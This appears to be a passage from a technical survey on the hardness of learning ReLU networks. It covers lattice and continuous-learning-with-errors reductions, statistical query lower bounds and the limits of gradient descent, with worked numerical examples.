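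Chen and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner for ReLU networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs would solve the learning with rounding problem in quasi-polynomial time, for $q$ polynomial in $n$. This result covers all algorithms, but it assumes that learning with rounding cannot be solved that fast. Cryptographers have derived the hardness of learning with rounding from that of the better-studied learning with errors problem only when the number of examples is limited relative to $q$. The hardness is still a conjecture for an arbitrary polynomial number of examples, which a learner would have.

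If the inputs are uniform random bits, lifting is unnecessary and one hidden layer is enough. Writing each entry of $x$ in binary makes $w\cdot x$ a linear function of the bits, and ReLUs with different biases can compute the remainder and the rounding. An efficient learner for two-layer networks on uniform bits would therefore solve the learning with rounding problem. Chen and colleagues state this corollary for squared error $1/4$, which must be a slip, because the constant prediction $\tfrac12$ achieves that error. The error has to be noticeably below the variance of the labels, which is about $1/12$ for large $p$.

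All neurons in these networks have the same weight direction $w$ and differ only in their biases and output weights, so they are as far from near-orthogonal as possible. Two-layer networks that compute parities also have neurons that share a single direction, and no statistical query algorithm can learn them on uniform bits without exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

Deeper networks can be hard to learn even for a learner that chooses its inputs. Chen and colleagues apply Daniely and Vardi's lifting to pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random functions, even by choosing where to evaluate them. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, this shows that ReLU networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn. By contrast, the algorithm described earlier for chosen inputs runs in polynomial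 time for networks with one hidden layer.

### The remaining case

The bound for binary labels does not apply when the learner sees $f(x)$ itself, even with independent mean-zero noise, because the squared labels still reveal the ring's plane. The agnostic bounds for single neurons do not apply when the network generates the labels, or when the learner only needs an error within a constant factor of the best. The two-hidden-layer theorem does not cover networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, and the hardness result for Boolean inputs does not carry over to them because lifting adds a layer. So none of these results rules out an efficient statistical query algorithm for noise-free two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. If an adversary may change each label slightly, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these networks, assuming lattice problems are hard.

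## Lattice-based hardness against all polynomial-time algorithms

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a similar result without an adversary, for labels with a little independent Gaussian noise. Their theorem covers every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that inspect individual examples, but it relies on a conjecture about lattices.

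Let the number of neurons $k$ grow faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$, and let the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise be any inverse polynomial in $d$. If a polynomial-time algorithm could weakly learn every two-layer ReLU network of this size from Gaussian inputs, then a quantum computer could approximate the length of the shortest vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor in polynomial time.

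### Lattices and continuous learning with errors

A lattice, such as the corners of a square grid, consists of all whole-number combinations of $n$ linearly independent vectors. If the given vectors are long and nearly parallel, it is hard to tell how long the shortest nonzero combination is. The problem in the theorem is to decide whether that length is below $t$ or at least $\alpha t$, given that one of the two holds. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, solves this in polynomial time only for factors $\alpha$ that are exponential in $n$. Cryptographers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm, classical or quantum, succeeds when $\alpha$ is polynomial in $n$, and they base encryption schemes on this conjecture.

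A problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) connects lattices to Gaussian data. Let $w$ be a hidden unit vector, $x$ a standard Gaussian input and $e$ a small Gaussian error with standard deviation $\beta$. The learner sees $x$ together with

$$z=\gamma\,w\cdot x+e\pmod 1,$$

where $z$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random and independent of $x$. For $d=1000$ and $\gamma=2\sqrt d\approx63$, the value of $z$ wraps around 63 times whenever $w\cdot x$ increases by 1.

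Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced this problem and proved that an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattices, provided that $\gamma\ge2\sqrt d$ and $\gamma/\beta$ is at most polynomial in $d$. Their proof uses the dual lattice, which contains every vector whose inner product with each lattice vector is a whole number. Take a point $u+v$, where $u$ belongs to the dual lattice and $v$ is a short unknown offset. For a lattice vector $p$,

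$$p\cdot(u+v)=p\cdot v\pmod 1,$$

because $p\cdot u$ is a whole number. If $p$ is a random lattice vector with a roughly Gaussian distribution, the pair $(p,\ p\cdot v \bmod 1)$ is almost a CLWE example whose hidden direction is that of $v$. Adding a little Gaussian noise removes the remaining difference. A CLWE solver can therefore find $v$ and with it the dual lattice point $u$. A quantum procedure that Regev devised in 2005 uses this ability to produce shorter random lattice vectors, and repeating it eventually gives vectors close to the shortest. Each repetition loses a factor of about $\sqrt d$ in length, and $\gamma$ must be at least $2\sqrt d$ to make up for the loss.

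Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) replace the quantum reduction with a classical one in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, but theirs starts from lattices of dimension about $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$.

### From CLWE examples to network labels

Li and colleagues turn CLWE examples into labelled examples of a ReLU network. Let $\varphi$ be the triangle wave with period 1 that satisfies

$$\varphi(t)=\begin{cases}t & \text{for } -\tfrac14\le t\le\tfrac14,\\ \tfrac12-t & \text{for } \tfrac14\le t\le\tfrac34.\end{cases}$$

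Applying $\varphi$ to $z$ removes the effect of the reduction modulo 1, because $\varphi$ has period 1, so $\varphi(z)=\varphi(\gamma\,w\cdot x+e)$. The slope of $\varphi$ is always $1$ or $-1$, so $\varphi(z)$ differs from $\varphi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)$ by at most $|e|$ and is a nearly exact label for that function. If $z$ was random, $\varphi(z)$ is unrelated to $x$.

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, had already used this step for any periodic function with bounded slope. But the leftover error depends on the input. It equals $e$ where the wave rises and $-e$ where it falls, and at a peak it can only lower the label. A learner designed for independent noise might fail on such labels, so the paper proves hardness only for learners that tolerate small adversarial errors.

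Li and colleagues hide the leftover error by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each label. Two Gaussians with this standard deviation whose means differ by $\delta$ assign any event probabilities that differ by at most $\delta/(2\sigma)$. Averaging over $e$, the altered label and an ideal label with pure Gaussian noise differ in this sense by at most

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}|e|}{2\sigma}=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

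For a learner that uses $m$ examples, the differences add up to at most $m$ times this amount. If $\beta\le\sigma/(100m)$, the learner's chance of success changes by at most 0.4 percentage points. With a million examples and $\sigma=0.01$, this means $\beta\le10^{-10}$. The choice of $\beta$ can depend on $m$ because CLWE is conjectured to be hard for every inverse-polynomial $\beta$.

A finite ReLU network cannot equal a periodic function everywhere, but it can equal $\varphi$ exactly on an interval $[-R,R]$. For a whole number $R$, let

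$$N(t)=(t+R)_+-(t-R)_++2\sum_{j=1}^{2R}\Big[\big(t+R+\tfrac14-j\big)_+-\big(t+R+\tfrac34-j\big)_+\Big],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ is the ReLU. This is a sum of $4R+2$ ReLUs. The first gives the function slope 1 from $-R$ onward, and the others reverse the slope at every peak and valley until the last one makes the function flat at $R$. For $R=1$ and $t=\tfrac14$, the first term is $\tfrac54$ and the bracket for $j=1$ is $\tfrac12-1$, which after doubling contributes $-1$. All other terms are zero, so the total is $\tfrac14$, the height of the peak. At $t=\tfrac12$ the first term is $\tfrac32$, the two brackets contribute $-1$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the total is 0, as it should be. Outside the interval, $N$ is zero.

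The target network is $N(\gamma\,w\cdot x)$. For $d=1000$ and $\gamma\approx63$, setting $R=380$ gives 1,522 neurons. The input $\gamma\,w\cdot x$ then leaves the interval only if $|w\cdot x|$ exceeds 6, which happens about twice in a billion examples. In a sample of a million examples, the labels will almost certainly all come from the periodic wave. In general, $R$ has to exceed $\gamma\sqrt{\log d}$ by a slowly growing factor to make the probability of leaving the interval smaller than every inverse polynomial, so the width has to be slightly more than $\sqrt{d\log d}$.

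The remaining step uses the learner to solve CLWE. As with binary labels, a weak learner can distinguish the network's labels from random ones, because the function it outputs predicts fresh examples better than the best constant only if the labels depend on the inputs.

### One direction, many biases

All 1,522 neurons in this example have the same weight direction $w$ and differ only in their biases and output weights. Every pair of weight vectors therefore has inner product 1, the opposite extreme from orthogonal neurons. The algorithms for linearly independent weight vectors, including the one that allows biases, do not apply here.

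The network also needs output weights of both signs, because a sum of ReLUs along one direction with positive output weights is a convex function of $w\cdot x$ and cannot oscillate. These weights are also large. With unit weight vectors, they are $\pm\gamma$ or $\pm2\gamma$, and their absolute values add up to about 190,000 in the example, while the norm of the wave is only $1/\sqrt{48}$, or about 0.14. Under the convention $\sum_i|a_i|\le1$, the norm would be about $7.5\times10^{-7}$ and the noise would shrink proportionally, so the theorem again concerns learning to inverse-polynomial accuracy.

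Squaring the label solved the ring and subset families but fails here. To see why, we can compute the Hermite coefficients of a rapidly oscillating function. For a standard Gaussian $s$ and a frequency $a$,

$$\big|\mathbf{E}[e^{ias}\,h_t(s)]\big|^2=e^{-a^2}\,\frac{a^{2t}}{t!}.$$

These are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean $a^2$, so nearly all the weight lies at degrees close to $a^2$. The lowest frequency in the wave is $a=2\pi\gamma$. For $d=1000$ and $\gamma=2\sqrt d$, its weight is concentrated near degree 158,000, and every Hermite moment of the wave up to degree 100 is smaller than $10^{-34{,}000}$.

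No transformation $T$ of the label lowers the frequency. Because the noise is independent of the input, the average of $T(y)$ for a given $x$ is still a function of $\gamma\,w\cdot x$ with period 1. Squaring doubles the lowest frequency, since $\varphi(t+\tfrac12)=-\varphi(t)$ and the square of the wave therefore has period $\tfrac12$. The ring's labels also grow with the size of the input, whereas those of the wave network never exceed $\tfrac14$ before the noise is added.

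This hardness result is consistent with the upper bound of 2 on the generative leap of ReLU networks, because that bound applies to a fixed network as $d$ grows. Here the frequency of the wave grows with $d$, and the degree-2 signal, though nonzero for each fixed network, shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in $d$.

Bruna and colleagues also study a close relative of CLWE and prove a lower bound that covers all statistical queries. In this problem, the learner sees only inputs with $z$ close to 0, which lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $w$, and must distinguish them from ordinary Gaussian inputs. When $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt d$, this takes exponentially many queries, even if the tolerance is exponentially small.

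### Lattice reduction on noise-free labels

Without noise, the triangle-wave networks are easy to learn. At every point, $\varphi(t)$ equals either $t$ or $\tfrac12-t$, up to a whole number, and both give the same value of $\cos(4\pi\varphi(t))$. A learner that sees the exact label $y=\varphi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)$ can therefore compute

$$\cos(4\pi y)=\cos(2\pi\,v\cdot x),\qquad v=2\gamma w.$$

Song, Zadik and Bruna give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds $v$, up to sign, from $d+1$ labels of this kind. It has three steps.

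1. Taking the inverse cosine of each label gives a number $u_i$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ such that $v\cdot x_i=s_iu_i+K_i$. The sign $s_i=\pm1$ and the whole number $K_i$ are unknown.
2. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can compute numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i\lambda_ix_i=0$. Taking the inner product with $v$ gives
$$\sum_i s_i\,(\lambda_iu_i)+\sum_i K_i\,\lambda_i=0.$$
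The learner knows all the $\lambda_iu_i$ and $\lambda_i$, and the unknown coefficients are whole numbers.
3. The LLL algorithm finds these coefficients. Once the learner knows them, $v\cdot x_i=s_iu_i+K_i$ is an ordinary system of linear equations for $v$.

An example with $d=1$ shows how one equation can determine several unknown whole numbers. Let $v=3.3$, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=\sqrt2$. The labels give $u_1=0.3$ and $u_2\approx0.3331$, and the equation becomes

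$$\sqrt2\,(0.3\,s_1+K_1)-(0.3331\,s_2+K_2)=0.$$

The correct solution is $s_1=1$, $K_1=3$, $s_2=-1$, $K_2=5$. The wrong choice $s_1=-1$, $K_1=5$, $s_2=-1$, $K_2=7$ misses zero by 0.02, so a learner that knew $u_1$ and $u_2$ to one decimal place could not rule it out. More digits eliminate such near misses. In $d$ dimensions, the equation has $2d+2$ unknown coefficients, and the LLL algorithm may return coefficients exponentially larger than the smallest ones. Song, Zadik and Bruna prove that with about $d^3$ bits of precision, only multiples of the correct solution remain.

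The method is therefore extremely sensitive to label noise. Its proof allows errors only up to $\exp(-(d\log d)^3)$, whereas the hardness theorem assumes inverse-polynomial noise. Together, the results show that the hardness of the wave networks comes from the noise as well as the oscillation.

The statistical query bounds do not apply to lattice reduction, just as they do not apply to Gaussian elimination for parities, because it uses the exact digits of individual examples. Shamir's bound for gradient methods applies to these same cosines without noise, and the 2017 bound of Song and colleagues covers similar periodic targets. *Continuous LWE* draws the same analogy with Gaussian elimination for CLWE without errors, and solves that problem with an earlier LLL method that needs about $d^2$ examples.

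### How much noise and how many neurons

Li and colleagues use the reduction of Gupte and colleagues to extend their theorem to much smaller noise. If $\sigma=2^{-d^{\eta}}$ with $0<\eta<\tfrac12$, a polynomial-time weak learner would solve the shortest vector problem to within a factor of $2^{O(n^{\eta/(1-\eta)})}$. For $\eta=\tfrac13$ this factor is $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, far better than the exponential factor of LLL, and Li and colleagues would regard such an improvement as a major breakthrough. Neither theorem covers noise between about $2^{-\sqrt d}$ and the tiny errors that lattice reduction tolerates.

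In this version the required width grows with $\log(1/\sigma)$, partly because the proof divides the average difference between the wave and the network by $\sigma$. The proof can avoid this division because the wave and the network give identical labels whenever the input lies in $[-R,R]$. The probability that the input falls outside this interval therefore bounds the difference between the two sets of examples at every noise level.

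Far fewer than $\sqrt d$ neurons are enough for hardness if $\gamma$ can be smaller. Gupte and colleagues prove that CLWE is hard for $\gamma=d^{\delta}$ with any fixed $\delta>0$, assuming that polynomial-time algorithms can't solve ordinary learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo a whole number. They start from a version of learning with errors whose secret vector has few nonzero entries, so the hidden direction $w$ is sparse. Combined with the triangle wave, this gives hard networks with only slightly more than $d^{\delta}$ neurons. This result doesn't conflict with the $(dk/\epsilon)^{O(k)}$ algorithms, which are for networks without biases and take superpolynomial time at this width anyway.

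The frequency cannot be much lower with this approach. When $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt{\log d}$, the factor $e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2}$ in the low-degree moments is only inverse polynomial in $d$, so a learner can find the hidden direction from averages.

### Networks without biases

The proof does not apply to networks without biases. If every neuron's weight vector points in the direction $w$ or $-w$ and there are no biases, the network reduces to at most two ReLUs, which are easy to learn.

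One could try to replace each bias $b_i$ by $b_ix_0$, where $x_0$ is an additional Gaussian input coordinate. Up to sign, the network then computes

$$|x_0|\;N\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,w\cdot x}{|x_0|}\right).$$

But this function reveals $w$. It is zero whenever $|x_0|$ is below $\gamma|w\cdot x|/R$, which happens for about one input in ten if $R=6\gamma$. Inputs with a large $|w\cdot x|$ are more likely to have a label of zero, and a squared-label query detects this. If we average over the rapid oscillation, then for large $R/\gamma$

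$$\mathbf{E}\big[y^2\big((w\cdot x)^2-1\big)\big]\approx-\frac4\pi\Big(\frac{\gamma}{R}\Big)^3\,\mathbf{E}[y^2].$$

For $R=6\gamma$ this is about $-0.6$ percent of the mean square. Independent noise does not change the left side. The signal is at least an inverse polynomial for every network of polynomial size, so a learner can find $w$ in polynomial time.

A hardness proof for networks without biases would need a different construction. In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues still listed polynomial-time learning of such networks with mixed signs as an open problem. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026) derives hardness for noise-free labels from worst-case lattice problems, but its networks have two hidden layers and its inputs are uniform on a finite grid.

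## What the bounds say about gradient descent in practice

Squaring the labels gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the ring and subset families, but gradient descent on the squared loss does not use squared labels. Each exact gradient is a set of correlational queries, so the 2020 bounds apply. When the number of neurons grows as a power of $d$ and the gradients are accurate only to an inverse polynomial, gradient descent cannot learn either family in polynomial time. This holds for every trained model of polynomial size and for any initial weights that do not depend on the target. Goel and colleagues explicitly include the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network's weights move so little that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

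### Why a larger network does not help

A larger network has more partial derivatives to correlate with the labels, but the orthogonality of the possible targets limits how much the extra ones help. Suppose the target $f$ comes from a family of $M$ orthogonal functions of norm 1, and each of the $p$ entries of every gradient receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. We compare training on $f$ with training on all-zero labels.

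From the same weights, the two gradients differ by $2\,\mathbf{E}[f\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta]$. If each partial derivative of $h_\theta$ has norm at most 1, the inequality behind the counting lemma shows that each entry of $\mathbf{E}[f\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta]$ has mean square at most $1/M$ over the family. The whole vector then has root-mean-square length at most $\sqrt{p/M}$. Noise of size $\sigma$ largely hides such a small shift, and after $T$ steps the probability of any outcome differs between the two runs, on average over the family, by at most

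$$\frac{T}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac pM}.$$

For the subset family with $d=1000$ and 1,024 neurons, $M$ is $2.6\times10^{23}$. With a million parameters, 100,000 steps and $\sigma=0.01$, the bound is 0.02, so training almost always proceeds as if every label were zero. With 100 million parameters, the bound rises only to 0.2.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, make a similar comparison with random binary labels instead of zeros. For parities of $d$ bits, they prove that noisy gradient descent on a polynomial-size network fails even with noise of variance $2^{-d/10}$ and nearly $2^{d/10}$ steps. Zhao's coupling argument, described earlier, also works for large $d$, but it requires a query tolerance proportional to $\sigma/(T\sqrt p)$. In the numerical example, that tolerance would be about $10^{-12}$, and the argument gives no useful bound.

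The argument needs some noise in the gradients. Abbe and Sandon note that with exact gradients, a network could start from weights that amplify tiny early differences. The argument also requires fresh or exact averages at every step, because a second step on the same batch introduces squared labels.

### Training on individual examples

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually estimates each gradient from one example or a small batch. In 2017, Song and colleagues counted all known variants of SGD as statistical query algorithms, but in 2020, Goel and colleagues stated that SGD is not a statistical query algorithm because it uses individual examples.

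A tiny model shows the difference. Let inputs and labels be bits, and let $h_w(x)=1-w\cdot x$ start from $w=0$. One step of size 1 on the loss $\tfrac12(h_w(x)-y)^2$ gives

$$w=(1-y)\,x.$$

If the label is 0, the weights are now an exact copy of the input. A step on the whole distribution would instead store the average of $(1-y)x$. If $y$ is a parity of two or more bits, every entry of that average is $\tfrac14$, whichever bits the parity involves. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) builds its simulations from models of this kind, where the rest of the network acts as a circuit that processes the stored values.

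Abbe and Sandon had already proved that SGD on single examples is universal in this sense. For every polynomial-time learner of binary functions, there is a polynomial-size network that SGD trains to nearly the same accuracy. The network's initial weights can be computed in polynomial time and do not depend on the target function. The result still holds under small inverse-polynomial perturbations of the weights at each step. One such network learns parities by Gaussian elimination, whereas noisy full-gradient descent cannot learn parities on any polynomial-size network.

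These networks are artificial, since their initial weights encode a program and training mostly fills its memory. But if the construction extends from bits to rounded Gaussian inputs, SGD on a suitable network can learn the ring and subset families by squaring stored labels, so a proof that SGD fails on these families would have to restrict the architecture or the initial weights.

Another obstacle, noted by Goel and colleagues, is that an unconditional lower bound for SGD on all architectures would prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a small network that fits the examples, and SGD could imitate that algorithm.

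### Batch size and precision

Averaging over a batch hides individual examples only if the gradients are also imprecise enough. Abbe and colleagues average each gradient over $b$ fresh examples and round its entries, which lie between $-1$ and 1, to multiples of $\Delta$. They find two regimes:

- If $b\Delta<\tfrac18$, SGD on a suitable model can imitate any learner that uses random examples.
- If $b\Delta^2$ exceeds a constant times $\log(Tp/\delta)$, statistical queries of tolerance $\Delta/8$ can imitate SGD, with at most $\delta$ additional error.

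In the first regime, exact counts can be recovered despite rounding, because the fraction of a batch with some property is a multiple of $1/b$ and the error is below $1/(2b)$. The simulation counts the examples that begin with a given string of bits, then extends the string at random in proportion to the counts, drawing a new batch each time. Once only one example in the batch matches the string, the counts for the remaining bits are all 0 or 1 and determine that example exactly. In the second regime, the batch average differs from the true average by about $1/\sqrt b$, which is too small to notice after rounding.

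For $\Delta=2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, the first regime covers batches of fewer than 128 examples, and the second begins at about a million examples times a logarithmic factor. Nobody knows exactly what SGD can do with batch sizes in between. For $\Delta=2^{-23}$, the first regime extends to batches of about a million examples.

If training uses the same $m$ examples at every step, the weights come to depend on that sample. The proof that statistical queries can imitate training then requires $m\Delta^2$ to exceed a constant times $Tp\log(1/\Delta)$. For $p=10^6$ parameters, $T=10^6$ steps and $\Delta=0.001$, this is about $7\times10^{18}$ examples, ignoring the constant. The theorem therefore sets no limit on training with realistic datasets. Abbe and colleagues do not think deep learning in practice behaves like their simulations, which need very particular initial weights.

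### Lower bounds for SGD itself

Statistical query bounds can also be misleading for simple networks. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, give an example in which the label is one unknown coordinate of an input in $\{-1,1\}^d$. They prove that a learner needs at least $\tau^2d/2$ queries if each query returns a vector of length at most 1, with an error of length at most $\tau$. When $d$ is a million, the usual conversion from tolerance to sample size predicts at least 700 queries or 700 examples per query, whatever the tolerance. Yet 30 random examples almost always identify the coordinate, because each wrong coordinate matches all 30 labels with probability only $2^{-30}$. They also cite an earlier result that SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network needs only about $\log d$ steps.

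The prediction is wrong because the oracle's error may point in the worst direction and cancel the whole signal, a vector of length $1/\sqrt d$. Sampling error spreads over all the coordinates, so the correct coordinate still stands out. SGD noise is not adversarial either, but it is hard to analyze because it depends on the data and changes with the weights.

Barzilai and Shamir analyze plain SGD directly, with one fresh example per step and no added noise. Their trained model begins with a linear map to $m$ neurons and may have any number of further layers. The target depends on $K$ hidden directions. Their theorem bounds the alignment between the model and the target, defined as the cosine of the smallest angle between the span of the first-layer weight vectors and the span of the hidden directions.

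The idea is easiest to see with one neuron. The gradient on example $x_t$ is a number $a_t$ times $x_t$, so after $T$ steps of size $\eta$

$$w_T=w_0-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_tx_t .$$

If the $a_t$ were constants of order 1, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction. After $T$ steps, its displacement would have length about $\eta\sqrt{Td}$ and a component of about $\eta\sqrt T$ along a hidden direction, so the alignment would stay near $1/\sqrt d$. An average gradient of length $\psi$ adds at most $\eta T\psi$ to that component, so it needs about $1/\psi^2$ steps to overtake the random part. For hard targets, $\psi$ is tiny as long as the alignment is small.

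In real training, $a_t$ depends on the current example and on all earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the comparison still holds if a few unusually large gradients do not dominate. They measure this with a gradient condition number $\kappa$, which compares the largest possible squared gradient at the first layer's output with its average square in the weakest direction. The theorem also assumes inputs with Gaussian-like tails, random initial weights of standard size, bounded gradients at the first layer's output, and step sizes at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, with further factors that depend on $m$ and $\kappa$. The dimension must exceed about $\kappa^2m^2$. For two-layer models with the correlation loss, however, they can treat each neuron separately and allow $m$ to be any polynomial in $d$.

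The concrete results use Gaussian inputs, bounded targets and the correlation loss $-y\,h_\theta(x)$. In one, the target is $\sin(u\cdot x)$ with $|u|=\sqrt d$, and the two-layer model has fixed output weights. With high probability, the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for $\exp(d^{1/3})$ steps, even if the trained neurons are sine functions. For $d=1000$ this is only about 22,000 steps, but the proof allows any exponent below $\tfrac12$ in place of $\tfrac13$.

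The other result covers targets whose Hermite moments vanish from degree 1 to $t-1$, for a fixed $t\ge2$. SGD then needs about $d^{t-1}$ steps, up to logarithms and factors that depend on $m$, $K$ and $\kappa$. A ring of sigmoid neurons meets the conditions on the target because it is bounded and has no moments below degree $r$. SGD therefore needs about $d^{r-1}$ steps on it if $\kappa$ stays bounded, even without the statistical query model. For two-layer models, Barzilai and Shamir prove such a bound on $\kappa$ when the target has one hidden direction and state that one also exists for several, but for deeper models they have to assume it.

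The theorem does not cover training a ReLU network on the squared loss, because the gradients grow with the error and have no fixed bound. It also does not cover the universal networks of Abbe and Sandon, because some of their gradients vanish during training, which makes $\kappa$ infinite. Whether $\kappa$ is large only for such contrived networks is an open question.

### The 2020 training experiment

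Goel and colleagues trained networks on the subset family in 14 dimensions. In the main experiment, the target was a sum of 128 tanh neurons ($s=7$), and the trained network had 640 tanh neurons and 10,241 parameters. Gradient descent on 6,000 examples brought the training error close to zero, but the error on 1,000 test examples stayed high. The same happened with binary labels, and with 256 ReLU neurons in the target and 1,280 in the trained network. The published curves are medians over ten runs.

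The outcome is consistent with the theorem but hardly tests it. There are only $\binom{14}{7}=3{,}432$ possible targets, so a computer could try them all on the 6,000 examples. With 6,000 examples, the tolerance is about 0.013, and the counting lemma's lower bound is then less than one query. The trained network also had more parameters than examples and memorized its training set, whereas the theorem describes training that receives almost no signal. A closer test would use fresh examples at every step and a dimension high enough to make exhaustive search impractical.

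### Hard networks and typical networks

Goel and colleagues extend their bound from the subset family to all two-layer networks, because a class is hard to learn if any part of it is. The extended bound is therefore a worst-case result. Within a hard family, however, gradient descent usually fails. If the initial weights are Gaussian, rotating them together with the target does not change how training proceeds, so a ring in one plane is as hard to learn as a ring in any other. Abbe and Sandon use the same kind of symmetry argument for parities.

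Outside these families, low-degree moments are usually nonzero. If a ring of 20 ReLU neurons keeps its directions but each output weight is set to $1$ or $-1$ by a coin flip, the products $a_ia_j$ with $i\ne j$ average to zero. The average squared size of the degree-$t$ moment is then $20\,c_t^2$, exactly as for orthogonal neurons. Degrees 0 to 2 account for nearly 98 percent of the network's average mean square, but for none of it when the signs alternate. Only two of the roughly one million sign patterns alternate all the way around the ring.

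Gradient descent can learn such low-degree parts. Vempala and Wilmes prove that, for bounded targets, gradient descent from random initial weights reaches the error of the best polynomial approximation of a given degree. The last few percent of the error may still be hard to remove. For example, if a target is the sum of a quadratic function and a small ring, gradient descent can fit the quadratic and then stall.

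The bounds do not show that trained networks or real datasets resemble the hard families. Real inputs are rarely Gaussian, and their labels need not come from a small network. For Gaussian inputs, if a quadratic fit predicts new examples noticeably better than a constant, the labels do not come from a pure ring or subset network whose moments vanish through degree 2.
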